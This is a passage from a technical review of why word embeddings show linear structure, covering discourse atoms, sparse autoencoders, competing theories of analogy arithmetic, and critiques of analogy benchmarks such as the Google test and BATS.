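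The atoms can find senses that a dictionary has missed. When Arora and colleagues used them to pick example sentences for *ring*, the top seven included one about commutative rings in algebra, a sense absent from WordNet. They say that on standard benchmarks for finding word senses, the final method is competitive with earlier systems that learn a separate vector for each sense. That is impressive because the method uses only the finished word vectors, not the sentences they were trained on.

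### From atoms to sparse autoencoders

Arora and colleagues described the senses of a word as lying in "linear superposition" in its vector. Elhage and colleagues, in their study of toy neural networks, used "superposition" for the more general possibility that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. They credited Arora and colleagues with the earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that they knew of. Discourse atoms are an early case, with about 2,000 directions in a 300-dimensional space. This works because each word uses only a few of these directions.

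Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to look for concepts inside language models, apply almost the same decomposition to a model's internal states. For a state x, they fit

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

where b is a constant vector, the d_j are the directions, and the weights f_j are zero or positive, with most of them zero. The main difference is in how the program finds the weights. Sparse coding searches for the best few atoms separately for each word. An autoencoder trains a small neural network that calculates all the weights in one step, which makes it practical for the very large number of states that a language model passes through.

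In the common design, training penalises the sum of the weights to keep most of them at zero. Training could lower this penalty just by making every d_j longer and every weight f_j smaller, so developers usually fix the length of each d_j at 1. As with discourse atoms, the weights need not sum to 1, and any natural length a concept might have becomes part of its weight.

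## Other explanations of the linear structure

Arora and colleagues derive both their lines and their weighted averages by assuming that text is generated by a random walk through topics and that word vectors point about equally in all directions. People do not write by random walk, and real word vectors may not spread so evenly. Several other derivations explain the linear structure without one or both of these assumptions, but they lead to different conclusions about whether the length of a difference vector means anything.

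### The narrow cone of word2vec

Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, challenged the assumption that word vectors spread evenly in all directions. They trained 50-dimensional skip-gram vectors on a widely used sample of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of about 70,000 words. They took 400 words, 100 from each of four frequency bands, and computed the inner product of each word's vector with the mean vector. If word vectors spread evenly, the mean would be near zero and the inner products would be small. Instead, all of the inner products were large and positive, because the word vectors lie in a narrow cone. Skip-gram's neighbour vectors point almost the opposite way.

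GloVe vectors showed no such pattern, so the cone doesn't come from language or from word embeddings in general. Mimno and Thompson trace it to negative sampling. Early in training, all inner products are near zero, so the program gives every pair, real or fake, a probability of about one half. At that point, the push from each fake neighbour is as strong as the pull from a real one. With five fakes for every real neighbour, the total push is five times as strong as the pull and drives the two sets of vectors apart. When Mimno and Thompson increased the number of fakes from 1 to 15, the average inner product with the mean rose, and ten random starts for each setting gave nearly identical results.

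Levy and Goldberg's formula also supports this, since with five fakes it puts the ideal inner product 1.6 below the PMI. Most pairs of words are largely unrelated, so most inner products should be negative. A simple way to lower them all at once is to put the word vectors on one side of the origin and the neighbour vectors on the other.

Arora and colleagues had largely answered the objection before anyone raised it, because their proofs need only a nearly constant partition function Z_c and a table of word vectors whose overall spread resembles that of a random one. Both are properties of the vocabulary as a whole and can be measured on any set of vectors. But this only weakens the assumption, and in a footnote to their 2018 paper they concede that the condition on Z_c makes word vectors isotropic "to some extent".

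A cone can violate the condition on Z_c, but the damage is easy to repair. Suppose each word vector is m + u_w, where m is the same for all words and the u_w spread evenly. Then

Z_c = exp(⟨c, m⟩) · Σ exp(⟨c, u_w⟩)

which changes with the topic if m is long. However, the factor exp(⟨c, m⟩) also appears in the numerator of every word's probability, so it cancels:

p(w | c) = exp(⟨c, u_w⟩) / Σ exp(⟨c, u_w'⟩)

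The vectors in the cone and the centred vectors u_w therefore describe exactly the same text, and the theorem applies to the centred ones. The second bulk property weakens only slightly. If m accounts for half of the average squared length, the ratio of the quadratic mean of the singular values to the smallest singular value rises from 1 to only about 1.4.

Adding the same vector m to every word vector doesn't change the differences between them, since (m + u_king) − (m + u_queen) = u_king − u_queen. This may partly explain why the cone does so little harm in practice, a question Mimno and Thompson left open. When they subtracted the mean from all vectors, the correlation with human ratings of word similarity fell from 0.283 to 0.271 on one test and rose from 0.556 to 0.575 on another.

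The cone is thus a weak objection to directions, but it matters for lengths. The random-walk model links a word's frequency to the length of u_w, which can be quite different from the length of the raw skip-gram vector, m + u_w. Testing that link on raw vectors therefore measures the wrong quantity.

### Distances, paraphrases and shifted PMI

*Word Embeddings as Metric Recovery in Semantic Spaces* (Hashimoto, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2016) kept the random walk but dropped the hidden topic. As Arora and colleagues describe it, the walk goes from word to word, and the probability that w' follows w is a function of the squared distance |v_w − v_w'|². If that function is a bell curve, the logarithm of the probability falls in proportion to the squared distance. Expanding the square gives the inner product ⟨v_w, v_w'⟩ plus a term for each word, so this model also explains why inner products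 fit PMI.

The walk explains less about analogies. It gives a reason why training would recover the distances between words, but the analogy holds only if *man*, *woman*, *king* and *queen* already form a parallelogram in the space the walk moves through, and the walk doesn't explain why they would.

Other researchers dropped the walk and started from paraphrase. In *Skip-Gram − Zipf + Uniform = Vector Additivity* (2017), Alex Gittens, Dimitris Achlioptas and Michael Mahoney count a word as a paraphrase of a set of words if it predicts nearly the same neighbours as the set does. *King* might paraphrase *man* and *royal* together. Suppose that *man* and *royal* occur independently of each other once we know a neighbour x. Bayes' rule then gives

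p(x | man, royal) ∝ p(x | man) · p(x | royal) / p(x)

In exact skip-gram, without negative sampling, each factor in the numerator is proportional to the exponential of the inner product between a word vector and x's neighbour vector. Multiplying the two exponentials adds the word vectors, so the numerator is proportional to the probability of x given a word with the vector v_man + v_royal. Dividing by p(x) breaks this proportionality unless p(x) is the same for all words.

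That is why the title subtracts Zipf, the law by which a few words make up most of any text, and adds a uniform distribution. The assumption of uniformity is plainly false of real language. The theorem is otherwise strong, because it puts the paraphrase at a small distance from the sum, not just at a small angle to it, and so covers lengths as well as directions.

Carl Allen and Timothy Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, avoided uniform frequencies by working with PMI, which already divides by p(x). For a word w* and a pair of words w₁ and w₂, the definitions give an exact identity:

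PMI(x, w*) = PMI(x, w₁) + PMI(x, w₂) + ρ(x) + σ(x) − τ

The term ρ(x) measures how far w* is from paraphrasing the pair. The term σ(x) measures how far w₁ and w₂ are from being independent given x, and τ measures how far they are from being independent overall. If all three are small for every x, the PMI rows of w₁ and w₂ add up to approximately the row of w*, and the same is true of vectors that fit those rows. For the analogy, the pair *king* and *woman* has to paraphrase the pair *queen* and *man*.

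The identity holds for any words, so it explains analogies only if the error terms are small. *Paraphrases Do Not Explain Word Analogies* (Louis Fournier and Ewan Dunbar, 2021) measured them and found that they are large. Large errors could still cancel each other out, but then the cancellation would need explaining, and paraphrase would not explain the analogies.

The 2022 thesis *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* sorts relations into types and derives a different geometric relationship between the related words for each type. Under this account, some relations may not correspond to one shared difference vector.

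Ethayarajh and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, looked for a condition on the counts themselves. They define the co-occurrence-shifted PMI of two words as

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y)

If inner products equalled PMI exactly, the squared distance between two words would be

|v_x − v_y|² = PMI(x, x) + PMI(y, y) − 2 PMI(x, y)

Suppose also that every word occurs next to itself in the same share of its uses. The right-hand side then simplifies to a constant minus csPMI(x, y), so pairs of words with equal csPMI are equally far apart. Opposite sides of a parallelogram are equally long, so csPMI must be the same for *king* and *queen* as for *man* and *woman*, and the same for *king* and *man* as for *queen* and *woman*. If these equalities hold and the four points lie in a plane, the arithmetic is exact.

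This condition is easy to check on a corpus and gives a specific prediction about vector length. But it requires inner products to fit PMI exactly, and in a few hundred dimensions they match only loosely.

### Words as lists of attributes

None of these accounts explains why the counts should have the required pattern. Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues (2025) propose a reason in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, inspired by psychology experiments that describe words by lists of features, such as royal or not royal.

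In their model, a word is a list of d attributes, each with the value +1 or −1, and every possible list is a word. Each attribute affects the word's company independently of the others. In the simplest case, where both values of every attribute are equally common, two words i and j co-occur with probability

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) · Π (1 ± s_k)

The symbol Π stands for a product over all attributes. The sign is plus if the words agree on attribute k and minus if they differ. The attribute's strength, s_k, is between 0 and 1.

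Two attributes, royalty with strength 0.6 and gender with strength 0.4, give four words. *King* and *queen* agree on royalty and differ on gender, so they co-occur 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 times as often as they would by chance. *King* and *woman* differ on both, so they co-occur only 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 times as often as they would by chance.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Write r and g for a word's royalty and gender. The PMI of two words is then

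PMI(i, j) = constant + 0.69 r_i r_j + 0.42 g_i g_j

where each coefficient is γ = ½ log((1 + s)/(1 − s)). Apart from the constant, this is the inner product of vectors with the entries 0.83r and 0.65g, because 0.83² ≈ 0.69 and 0.65² ≈ 0.42. If we count female as +1, *king* is at (0.83, −0.65), *man* at (−0.83, −0.65) and *woman* at (−0.83, 0.65). Then *king* minus *man* plus *woman* is (0.83, 0.65), which is exactly the vector for *queen*.

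The derivation doesn't assume a random walk or a hidden topic, and the vectors don't have to spread evenly. It depends almost entirely on the assumption that the attributes act independently. The assumption about ratios behind Arora and colleagues' derivation now follows from independence, since p(χ | king)/p(χ | queen) and p(χ | man)/p(χ | woman) both depend only on the gender of χ. Independence could be seen as the ratio assumption in new words, but it at least specifies what kind of regularity in language would make the ratios match, and it has consequences that the ratio assumption alone doesn't have.

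One of them concerns length. The step from *king* to *queen* has length 2 × 0.65 = 1.3, and the step from *man* to *king* has length 2 × 0.83 ≈ 1.7. In general, the squared length of a concept's difference vector is

4γ = 2 log((1 + s)/(1 − s))

The ratio inside the logarithm is how often two words co-occur when they agree on the attribute, divided by how often they co-occur when they differ on it, other things being equal. In this model, the length of the gender vector therefore measures how strongly gender affects which words co-occur. This gives a contrast such as male against female a natural unit, which it seemed to lack.

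**The spectrum.** Mathematicians describe a symmetric table by its eigenvectors. Each eigenvector is a pattern of numbers over the vocabulary, and its eigenvalue gives the strength with which that pattern contributes to the table. The collection of eigenvalues is called the spectrum. The best K-dimensional word vectors, in the sense of least squares, keep the K strongest patterns. Korchinski and colleagues calculate the patterns for M, the table of the ratios P(i, j)/P(i)P(j) before taking logarithms. For the four words they are:

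| Pattern | Eigenvalue | *man* | *woman* | *king* | *queen* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 4 | + | + | + | + |
| Royalty | 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 | − | − | + | + |
| Gender | 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 | − | + | − | + |
| Royalty times gender | 4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.96 | + | − | − | + |

*Man* and *woman* are indistinguishable in two dimensions. Adding a third dimension makes the analogy exact, but adding a fourth makes it fail. In the bottom row, *king* minus *man* plus *woman* equals −3, while *queen* has +1. The cosine between the two gender differences drops from 1 to 0.25.

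With more attributes, products of attributes can displace weaker attributes from the vectors. If two attributes have strengths 0.9 and 0.8, their product has strength 0.72 and enters the vectors before an attribute of strength 0.3. No choice of dimension then keeps every attribute without also keeping a product. Taking logarithms solves this, because the PMI table contains one pattern for each attribute and none for the products.

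The spectrum also raises an objection to the random-walk model. If word vectors spread evenly over all directions, the PMI table would have d equal eigenvalues. Korchinski and colleagues show that its eigenvalues on Wikipedia cover a broad range, and they point out that the strongest patterns relate to meaning, which an even spread would give no reason to expect. This refutes the literal assumption of isotropy but not the weaker version, which allows unequal spread as long as no direction is too weak. However, the weaker version doesn't explain the shape of the spectrum.

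Korchinski and colleagues sought to explain four facts about analogies, three of which follow from the patterns above. The strongest eigenvectors already separate meanings, because single attributes usually rank above products. Accuracy rises with the number of dimensions and then levels off, because each new dimension adds another attribute until none are left. PMI does better than M because the logarithm removes the products. In a test with a Wikipedia vocabulary of 10,000 words and the 19,544 Google analogy questions, vectors from the logarithm were more accurate than vectors from M, and their accuracy levelled off instead of declining.

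Hsiao-Yu Chiang, Jose Camacho-Collados and Zachary Pardos (2020) found that analogies still work after removing from the corpus the co-occurrences of the pairs that illustrate the relation, such as *king* with *queen* and *man* with *woman*. In the model this is a small change. With eight attributes there are 256 words, and their table has 65,536 entries. Deleting all pairs that differ only in gender changes 256 of these entries, one in each row. The attribute eigenvalues are proportional to 256, while the deletion can shift them only by about √256 = 16. The co-occurrences of *king* with every other word reflect its gender, so losing one of them hardly matters. When Korchinski and colleagues deleted the corresponding entries from the Wikipedia table, accuracy fell very little.

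This result fits the attribute model but doesn't favor it over the random walk model. Arora and colleagues estimate v_king − v_queen from 68,430 noisy equations, one for each word, and deleting the pair's co-occurrences corrupts only two of them. The result is harder to reconcile with the shifted PMI explanation, whose condition for an analogy includes csPMI(king, queen). That term depends on how often the two words occur together and falls to minus infinity if they never do, yet the arithmetic still works. The condition may describe an unmodified corpus well enough, but it can't be why vectors of a few hundred dimensions solve analogies.

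The exact result holds up well when the PMIs are noisy or words are missing. With random noise added to every PMI, the noise's largest eigenvalue grows with the square root of the number of words, while the attribute eigenvalues grow in proportion to that number. The pattern is therefore less affected by noise when the vocabulary is large. Using too many dimensions brings back the noise and lowers accuracy. This is close to Arora and colleagues' noise-reduction argument but doesn't need their assumptions, so that part of their explanation may well be right even if the random walk is wrong.

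Korchinski and colleagues also deleted 85% of the words at random from a model with 12 attributes. This removed more than 97% of the table, but analogies among the remaining words still worked. Gaps in a real vocabulary aren't random, however. English has many words for royal people of both sexes, for example, but none for royal car parts.

The simulations assume that all words are equally common, as does the theorem of Gittens and colleagues. This assumption is not important, because the exact result for PMI also holds for attributes with unequal frequencies. A variant with a third, neutral value covers words that have no gender, like *carburettor*, and the analogies still hold up to small corrections.

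Ambiguity is a more serious difficulty. Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that a word like *bank* complicates the statistics, since it would need two lists of attributes. The co-occurrence probabilities of a word with two senses are an average of two products, so their logarithms aren't sums over attributes. The model gives difference vectors a natural length, but it doesn't yet explain the weights of senses, which are what the second reading of the hypothesis most needs lengths for.

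### Learning one pattern at a time

The attribute model assumes that training finds the strongest patterns in a table of counts. It was uncertain whether word2vec does this, because Levy and Goldberg had identified the table that word2vec would fit with enough dimensions, but not which approximation of that table it learns with only a few hundred.

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solve this for a close relative of word2vec. They replace the training objective by its Taylor approximation for small inner products, give each word a single vector, and choose weights for the word pairs so that all of them count equally. Training then amounts to an ordinary least-squares fit of inner products to a table with the entries

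M*(i, j) = 2 (R − 1)/(R + 1)

where R is the ratio whose logarithm is the PMI. For R near 1 this almost equals PMI. For the earlier example with R = 20 it is 1.8 instead of 3.0, and for pairs that never co-occur it is −2, where PMI is minus infinity.

If the vectors start out very small, training learns the eigenvectors of this table one after another. A pattern with eigenvalue λ appears after a time of about (1/λ) log(λ/s₀²), where s₀ is its initial size, so doubling the eigenvalue roughly halves this time. On two billion words of Wikipedia, the first three patterns corresponded to biography, government and geography. Stopping training early has the same effect as using fewer dimensions.

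The approximation comes close to the real program. The table compares accuracies on the Google analogy questions for vectors of 200 dimensions.

| Vectors | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Word2vec (skip-gram) | 68.0% |
| Approximate word2vec | 65.1% |
| Strongest patterns of M* | 66.3% |
| Strongest patterns of PMI, negative values set to zero | 50.6% |
| Strongest patterns of PMI | 8.4% |

The 8.4% is hard to reconcile with the claim that PMI is the right table. Karkada and colleagues explain that a least-squares fit is determined mostly by the large negative values of pairs that rarely or never occur together. Korchinski and colleagues avoided this by adding 0.01 to every ratio before taking the logarithm, which limits how negative it can get. No pair in their model is that rare, so the problem can't arise there. Analogies probably need something like a logarithm for ordinary pairs and a floor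 for rare ones, and M* has both.

This theory explains almost completely which patterns word2vec learns. Because it makes no assumption about how people produce text, it doesn't explain why those patterns make *king* minus *queen* parallel to *man* minus *woman*. On this question, Karkada and colleagues collected the difference vectors of about 30 word pairs for each relation and compared their spectrum with that of random vectors plus one shared vector. The two spectra matched closely for several relations and numbers of dimensions. The shared vector came from a handful of the strongest patterns, and for verb tenses, several of these related to history or change over time.

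Arora and colleagues' cosines left open whether the part of a difference vector outside the shared direction is noise. The match suggests that most of it is. But a spectrum can reveal only another strong shared pattern, so weaker structure could still be present.

The order in which a model learns patterns depends on the training objective as well as on language. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) studies a simplified model of next-word prediction and shows that it learns all the patterns at the same time when the objective is suitably weighted.

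Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, calculate how parallel the differences become. They study networks without nonlinear steps that learn to label examples by two concepts, such as shape and colour. The cosine between the shape difference for red objects and the shape difference for blue ones is

(1 − ν)/(1 + ν)

where ν is the eigenvalue of the interaction between shape and colour, divided by the eigenvalue of shape. The four-word table above has the same structure. Its interaction has eigenvalue 0.96 and gender has 1.6, so ν is 0.6 and the cosine is 0.25, as before.

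At the end of training, ν is the geometric mean of its values in the inputs and in the labels. The differences become perfectly parallel if either the inputs or the labels are free of interactions, and their cosine ends at 1/3 if ν is 0.5 in both. Yang and colleagues also trained a real image network, in which the cosine rose, fell back and settled well below 1. Their formulas don't apply directly to word2vec, but under them differences normally end up only partly parallel, so a cosine below 1 needn't mean that training was too short or the data too noisy.

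### The same question in language models

Yibo Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, ask why next-word prediction should produce concept directions. In their model, hidden concepts with two possible values each determine both the text so far and the next word. Training uses gradient descent to adjust the vectors step by step so that the predicted probabilities match the real ones. They argue that the usual training objective and the behaviour of gradient descent together favour linear representations.

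This explanation is unusual in giving gradient descent a role. When the right answer is certain, no finite vectors give it a probability of exactly 1, so training keeps lengthening the vectors while their directions stabilize. Yang and colleagues describe the result as a proof that the difference vectors for a concept become perfectly parallel in the limit, but note that networks seldom reach that point in practice.

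On this account, the directions come from the data, while the lengths depend partly on when training stopped. It is the only account here that gives a positive reason to ignore a concept's magnitude, but that reason applies only to this kind of objective. A least-squares fit to a table of counts has finite best values, so lengths in GloVe or squared-norm vectors don't grow without limit.

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo et al., 2025) tests whether a single linear formula can turn a model's internal state for the subject of a factual relation, such as a country, into its state for the object, such as the country's capital. This is a weaker requirement than a shared difference vector, because the formula may stretch and rotate the state as well as shift it. How well the formula worked correlated strongly with how often subjects and objects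 occur together in the training text. A linear formula consistently worked for relations whose subjects and objects co-occur at least about 1,000 times for the language model OLMo-7B, and about 2,000 times for GPT-J.

This may not conflict with the finding that embeddings still solve analogies after the pairs are deleted. A word's gender or number affects all of its contexts, whereas little besides sentences that mention both could connect Burkina Faso with Ouagadougou. Merullo and colleagues report a correlation, and pairs that often co-occur also tend to consist of common words, for which a model has more evidence of every kind, so the pair's frequency may not be the cause.

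### Measurements that would separate the accounts

The attribute model produces linear structure without a random walk or evenly spread vectors, so neither is necessary. More evidence that vector differences are roughly parallel therefore won't help to choose between explanations. The explanations differ on vector lengths, what remains after subtracting the shared difference, and the effect of deleting text.

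The random-walk theorem, shifted PMI and the attribute model all imply that *king* minus *queen* is as long as *man* minus *woman*. The accounts of Jiang and colleagues and of Park and colleagues require only that the two differences point in the same direction. Researchers usually report cosines, which don't depend on length and so can't be used to distinguish these predictions. Reporting how much the lengths vary within each relation, alongside the cosines, would take one more line of code.

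The attribute model also predicts how the lengths of difference vectors vary between relations. One can estimate the strength of gender from the counts by taking the ratio of how often words of the same gender co-occur to how often words of opposite gender do, when the words are otherwise alike. Twice the logarithm of this ratio should equal the squared length of the average gender difference in vectors that fit PMI. If the prediction held for gender, plurality, tense and other relations, it would be good evidence that each contrast has its own magnitude. The parallelograms would still exist if it failed, but the model would no longer give a reason to treat their size as meaningful.

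In the random-walk account, whatever is left of *king* minus *queen* after subtracting the average gender difference is noise, so the remainders of different pairs should not fall into groups. If attributes interact, pairs that share a second attribute should have similar remainders. *King* minus *queen* and *prince* minus *princess* both involve royalty, so their remainders should resemble each other more than either resembles the remainder of *actor* minus *actress*. Testing this requires no new training, only existing vectors and enough pairs per relation to sort them by a second attribute.

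Removing the sentences that contain both words of a pair and retraining can test whether linear structure depends on each word's whole range of contexts or on how often the two words occur together. For word embeddings, the results favour the whole range of contexts. One could test a language model by removing most sentences that mention both a country and its capital, keeping the frequency of each name the same, and checking whether the linear formula still forms. If it does, the threshold that Merullo and colleagues found reflects how common the individual words are. If it doesn't, factual relations in language models get their linear structure in a different way from gender in word2vec.

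## How much the analogy tests show

Theories of linear structure are mostly attempts to explain why vector arithmetic solves analogies. But a solver can answer many analogy questions correctly even if the difference vectors aren't parallel. Several researchers have found that this isn't rare, so analogy scores aren't good evidence for directions.

### Three similarities in one score

With word vectors of length 1, the usual rule for "a is to b as c is to what?" gives each candidate d the score

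cos(d, c) − cos(d, a) + cos(d, b)

Levy and Goldberg found the arithmetic much less puzzling in this form, which also makes it easy to see how a word can win without a parallel step. Take the question "*man* is to *woman* as *nurse* is to what?" with these invented cosines:

| Candidate | With *nurse* | With *woman* | With *man* | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *midwife* | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
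| *doctor* | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| *nurse* | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The solver can't answer *nurse*, because that word is in the question, so *midwife* wins. It is close to both *nurse* and *woman*. But the inner product of the two steps is

(v_midwife − v_nurse) · (v_woman − v_man) = 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0

The step from *nurse* to *midwife* is therefore at right angles to the step from *man* to *woman*.

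One large similarity can also produce a wrong answer. For "*London* is to *England* as *Baghdad* is to what?", Levy and Goldberg's solver returned *Mosul* instead of *Iraq*. *Iraq* is closer to *England* than *Mosul* is, and slightly further from *London*. Together these differences give *Iraq* an advantage of 0.034. But *Mosul* has a cosine of 0.755 with *Baghdad*, compared with 0.631 for *Iraq*, so *Mosul* gets the higher total score.

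Levy and Goldberg balanced the three similarities by multiplying and dividing them instead of adding and subtracting. Accuracy on the Google questions rose from 62.7% to 66.7% for word embeddings, and from 45.1% to 68.2% for the very long rows of the PMI table with negative values set to zero. The regularities are therefore already in the counts. Multiplying and dividing similarities doesn't correspond to adding a step to a vector, so the higher scores aren't evidence for such a step.

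Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, rearranged the original score to isolate the part that depends on parallel differences. Apart from a factor for vector length, it equals

c · d + (b − a) · (d − c) + (b − a) · c

where the letters now stand for the word vectors. The first term is the similarity of c to the answer, and the second is large when the two steps are long and parallel. The third is the same for every candidate. For *midwife*, the terms are 0.7, 0 and 0.2.

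In skip-gram vectors trained on Google News, the average of the second term was positive for all 40 relations tested, but almost always smaller than the first. The verb errors made by Levy and Goldberg's solver also suggest that similarity to c dominates. When it missed a verb form, it was over ten times as likely to return another form of the right verb as the right form of another verb.

### When the input words can win

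Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested skip-gram vectors trained on web pages and Wikipedia, and let the solver return any word, including a, b and c. The word nearest to the computed point was c in 93% of cases and b in 5%.

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, repeated this with the Google News vectors. Accuracy on the Google questions fell from 74% to 21%, and from 75% to 47% with Levy and Goldberg's multiplicative rule. They report that Natalie Schluter's *The Word Analogy Testing Caveat* (2018) had described a similar drop.

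The exclusion also affected well-known examples of bias. "*Man* is to *computer programmer* as *woman* is to *homemaker*" appears in the title of a 2016 paper, but without the exclusion the solver answers *computer programmer*. Nissim and colleagues accept that embeddings absorb human biases, but they object that the usual code makes the unbiased answer impossible.

A natural explanation for these results is that the step from a to b is too short to get away from c. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, suggest this, but Fournier and colleagues found that the steps are about as long as the word vectors themselves. The problem is that they don't point closely enough toward the answer. For vectors of length 1, d has a higher score than c only if

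(b − a) · (d − c) > 1 − cos(c, d)

The squared length of d − c is 2(1 − cos(c, d)). If the two steps are equally long, the condition therefore holds exactly when the cosine between them is more than 0.5, or the angle is less than 60 degrees.

This is a demanding condition. Arora and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.51 between a difference vector and the shared direction. If the remainders are unrelated, the cosine between two individual differences is only about 0.51², or 0.26, so we should expect the solver to return c. The drop in accuracy rules out nearly equal differences, but the differences could still share a direction. If all the differences in a relation had cosines of 0.4 with one another, the direction would be very clear, yet the solver would still return c.

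### Solving analogies without the analogy

To find out how much the step contributes, Linzen compared the usual rule with simpler ones. One ignores a and b and returns the nearest neighbour of c. Another ignores only a and returns the word nearest to b + c. All of them exclude the input words from the possible answers. The table gives their average accuracy on the 14 relations of the Google test for vectors trained with different window sizes.

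| Words on each side in training | Usual rule | Nearest to c | Nearest to b + c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

With the two larger context windows, a solver that never computes a difference between word vectors gets more than half as many answers right as the usual solver. The embedding trained with the smallest window would rank last by accuracy under the usual rule, but it provides the best evidence for a consistent step, because the usual rule improves most on the simpler rules there.

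The gain also depends on the relation. For plurals, the nearest neighbour of c was correct 70% of the time (with a window of five), and Rogers and colleagues report that the usual rule improved on this by only ten percentage points. Subtracting the step instead of adding it still gave the right plural 45% of the time. High accuracy on plurals therefore mainly shows that *bananas* is close to *banana*. For superlatives such as *worst*, the simpler rules did poorly. The usual rule did better than the simpler rules for every relation, so the step contributes something.

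Linzen also reversed the questions. If the step from singular to plural is consistent, so is the step back, and accuracy should hardly change. It fell by 0.11 on average, with larger drops for common capitals (from 0.90 to 0.53) and for American cities and their states (from 0.69 to 0.17). The nearest-neighbour rule's accuracy tended to change in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.72 across relations. The drop for cities may be partly due to the scoring, since a city has one state but a state has many cities, and only one of them counts as correct in each question.

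Rogers and colleagues also found, using GloVe vectors, that the solver succeeded less often when the answer was further from c. In another test, they kept *marry* as c and *remarry* as the answer, and took the step from ten other pairs. Only *apply* and *reapply* gave the right answer; the other nine pairs gave *fiancée*, *betrothed*, *eloped*, *marries* or *marrying*. Since only the step changed between these questions, this shows directly that the difference made by *re-* varies from verb to verb. The margins were small, though. With *tell* and *retell*, for example, *betrothed* scored 0.51 and *remarry* 0.49.

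### A broader set of relations

The Google test covers few kinds of relation, and about a quarter of its questions are about countries and capitals. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduces a more balanced test, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, making almost 100,000 questions. BATS accepts more than one answer to some questions, such as both *mammal* and *canine* for *dog*.

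Lee and colleagues contrast the 75% reported for GloVe on the Google test with a score below 30% on BATS. Gladkova and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because it uses the same vectors for both tests. Their GloVe vectors scored 80.4% on the Google test and 28.5% on BATS. The Association for Computational Linguistics' results page, *Bigger analogy test set (State of the art)*, breaks down the accuracy of similar vectors by type of relation.

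| Type of relation | Examples | GloVe | Skip-gram |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inflection | *student* : *students*, *strong* : *stronger* | 59.9% | 61.0% |
| Word formation | *able* : *unable*, *bake* : *baker* | 10.2% | 11.2% |
| Dictionary relations | *sofa* : *couch*, *car* : *engine* | 10.9% | 9.1% |
| Facts about the world | *Athens* : *Greece*, *dog* : *bark* | 31.5% | 26.5% |

Accuracy also varies widely within each type. Gladkova and colleagues tested individual relations with vectors made from the strongest patterns of the PMI table. These vectors averaged 22%. They scored 77% on countries and capitals and 71% on regular plurals, but zero on animals and their shelters and on adding *-less* to a noun. On male and female words, the most famous case, they scored 25%. Levy and Goldberg's skip-gram vectors had scored 76% on the Google test's gender questions, although the different vectors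 must explain part of the gap.

For "*cherry* is to *red* as *potato* is to what?", the solver tends to answer *potatoes* because it favours close neighbours of the third word. This preference helps with plurals, since inflected forms are usually close neighbours, but hurts with colours. Accuracy, whether high or low, is therefore poor evidence of whether a relation corresponds to a direction. Rare words may also account for some low scores.

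Excluding the input words causes some mistakes too. If the question is "*snow* is to *white* as *sugar* is to what?", the right answer is *white*, which the solver can't return. This may be why skip-gram's accuracy on facts about the world rose from 19.8% to 20.3% when Fournier and colleagues allowed the input words. Its accuracy on inflection fell from 68.6% to 9.9%.

Rogers and colleagues got much better results with LRCos, which uses a classifier instead of adding the difference between one pair of words. To find the counterpart of *king*, it trains the classifier on words such as *sister* and *wife*, then looks for a word in that class that is close to *king*. It does just as well when the input words are allowed as answers. The vectors therefore contain information about many relations that the arithmetic misses, but this doesn't show that the differences between paired words are parallel.

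Synonyms and antonyms fail for a more basic reason. As Kafe (2019) points out in *Fitting Semantic Relations to Word Embeddings*, these relations are symmetric, so the same words can appear on either side. If the step from *sofa* to *couch* is v, the step from *couch* to *sofa* is −v, and no single direction fits both. Kafe found that neither LRCos nor averaging the steps of many pairs could learn symmetric relations, but both methods beat the baseline on asymmetric ones, such as a thing and its category or a whole and its part.

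### Measuring parallelism directly

Fournier and colleagues propose replacing analogy accuracy with two measures that don't use a nearest-neighbour search. The first, the offset concentration score, is the average cosine between the difference vectors of a relation. It is 1 if the vectors all point in the same direction and about 0 if their directions are random.

However, a positive score doesn't show that the vectors represent the relation. If countries lie in one region of the space and capitals in another, the differences between mismatched pairs, such as *Beijing* minus *France* and *Paris* minus *China*, will also point roughly the same way. Fournier and colleagues credit Schluter with the idea that training may separate classes of words this way.

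The second measure, the pairing consistency score, therefore compares true pairs with shuffled ones, in which each country gets the wrong capital. It is the probability that the cosine between two true differences is higher than the cosine between two shuffled ones. A score of 0.5 is chance level, and a score of 1 means that every cosine between true differences is higher than every cosine between shuffled ones. The table gives averages over the ten BATS relations of each type.

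| Type of relation | Concentration, true pairs (skip-gram) | Concentration, shuffled pairs (skip-gram) | Pairing consistency (skip-gram) | Pairing consistency (GloVe) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inflection | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 | 0.860 |
| Word formation | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 | 0.710 |
| Facts about the world | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 | 0.623 |
| Dictionary relations | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 | 0.550 |

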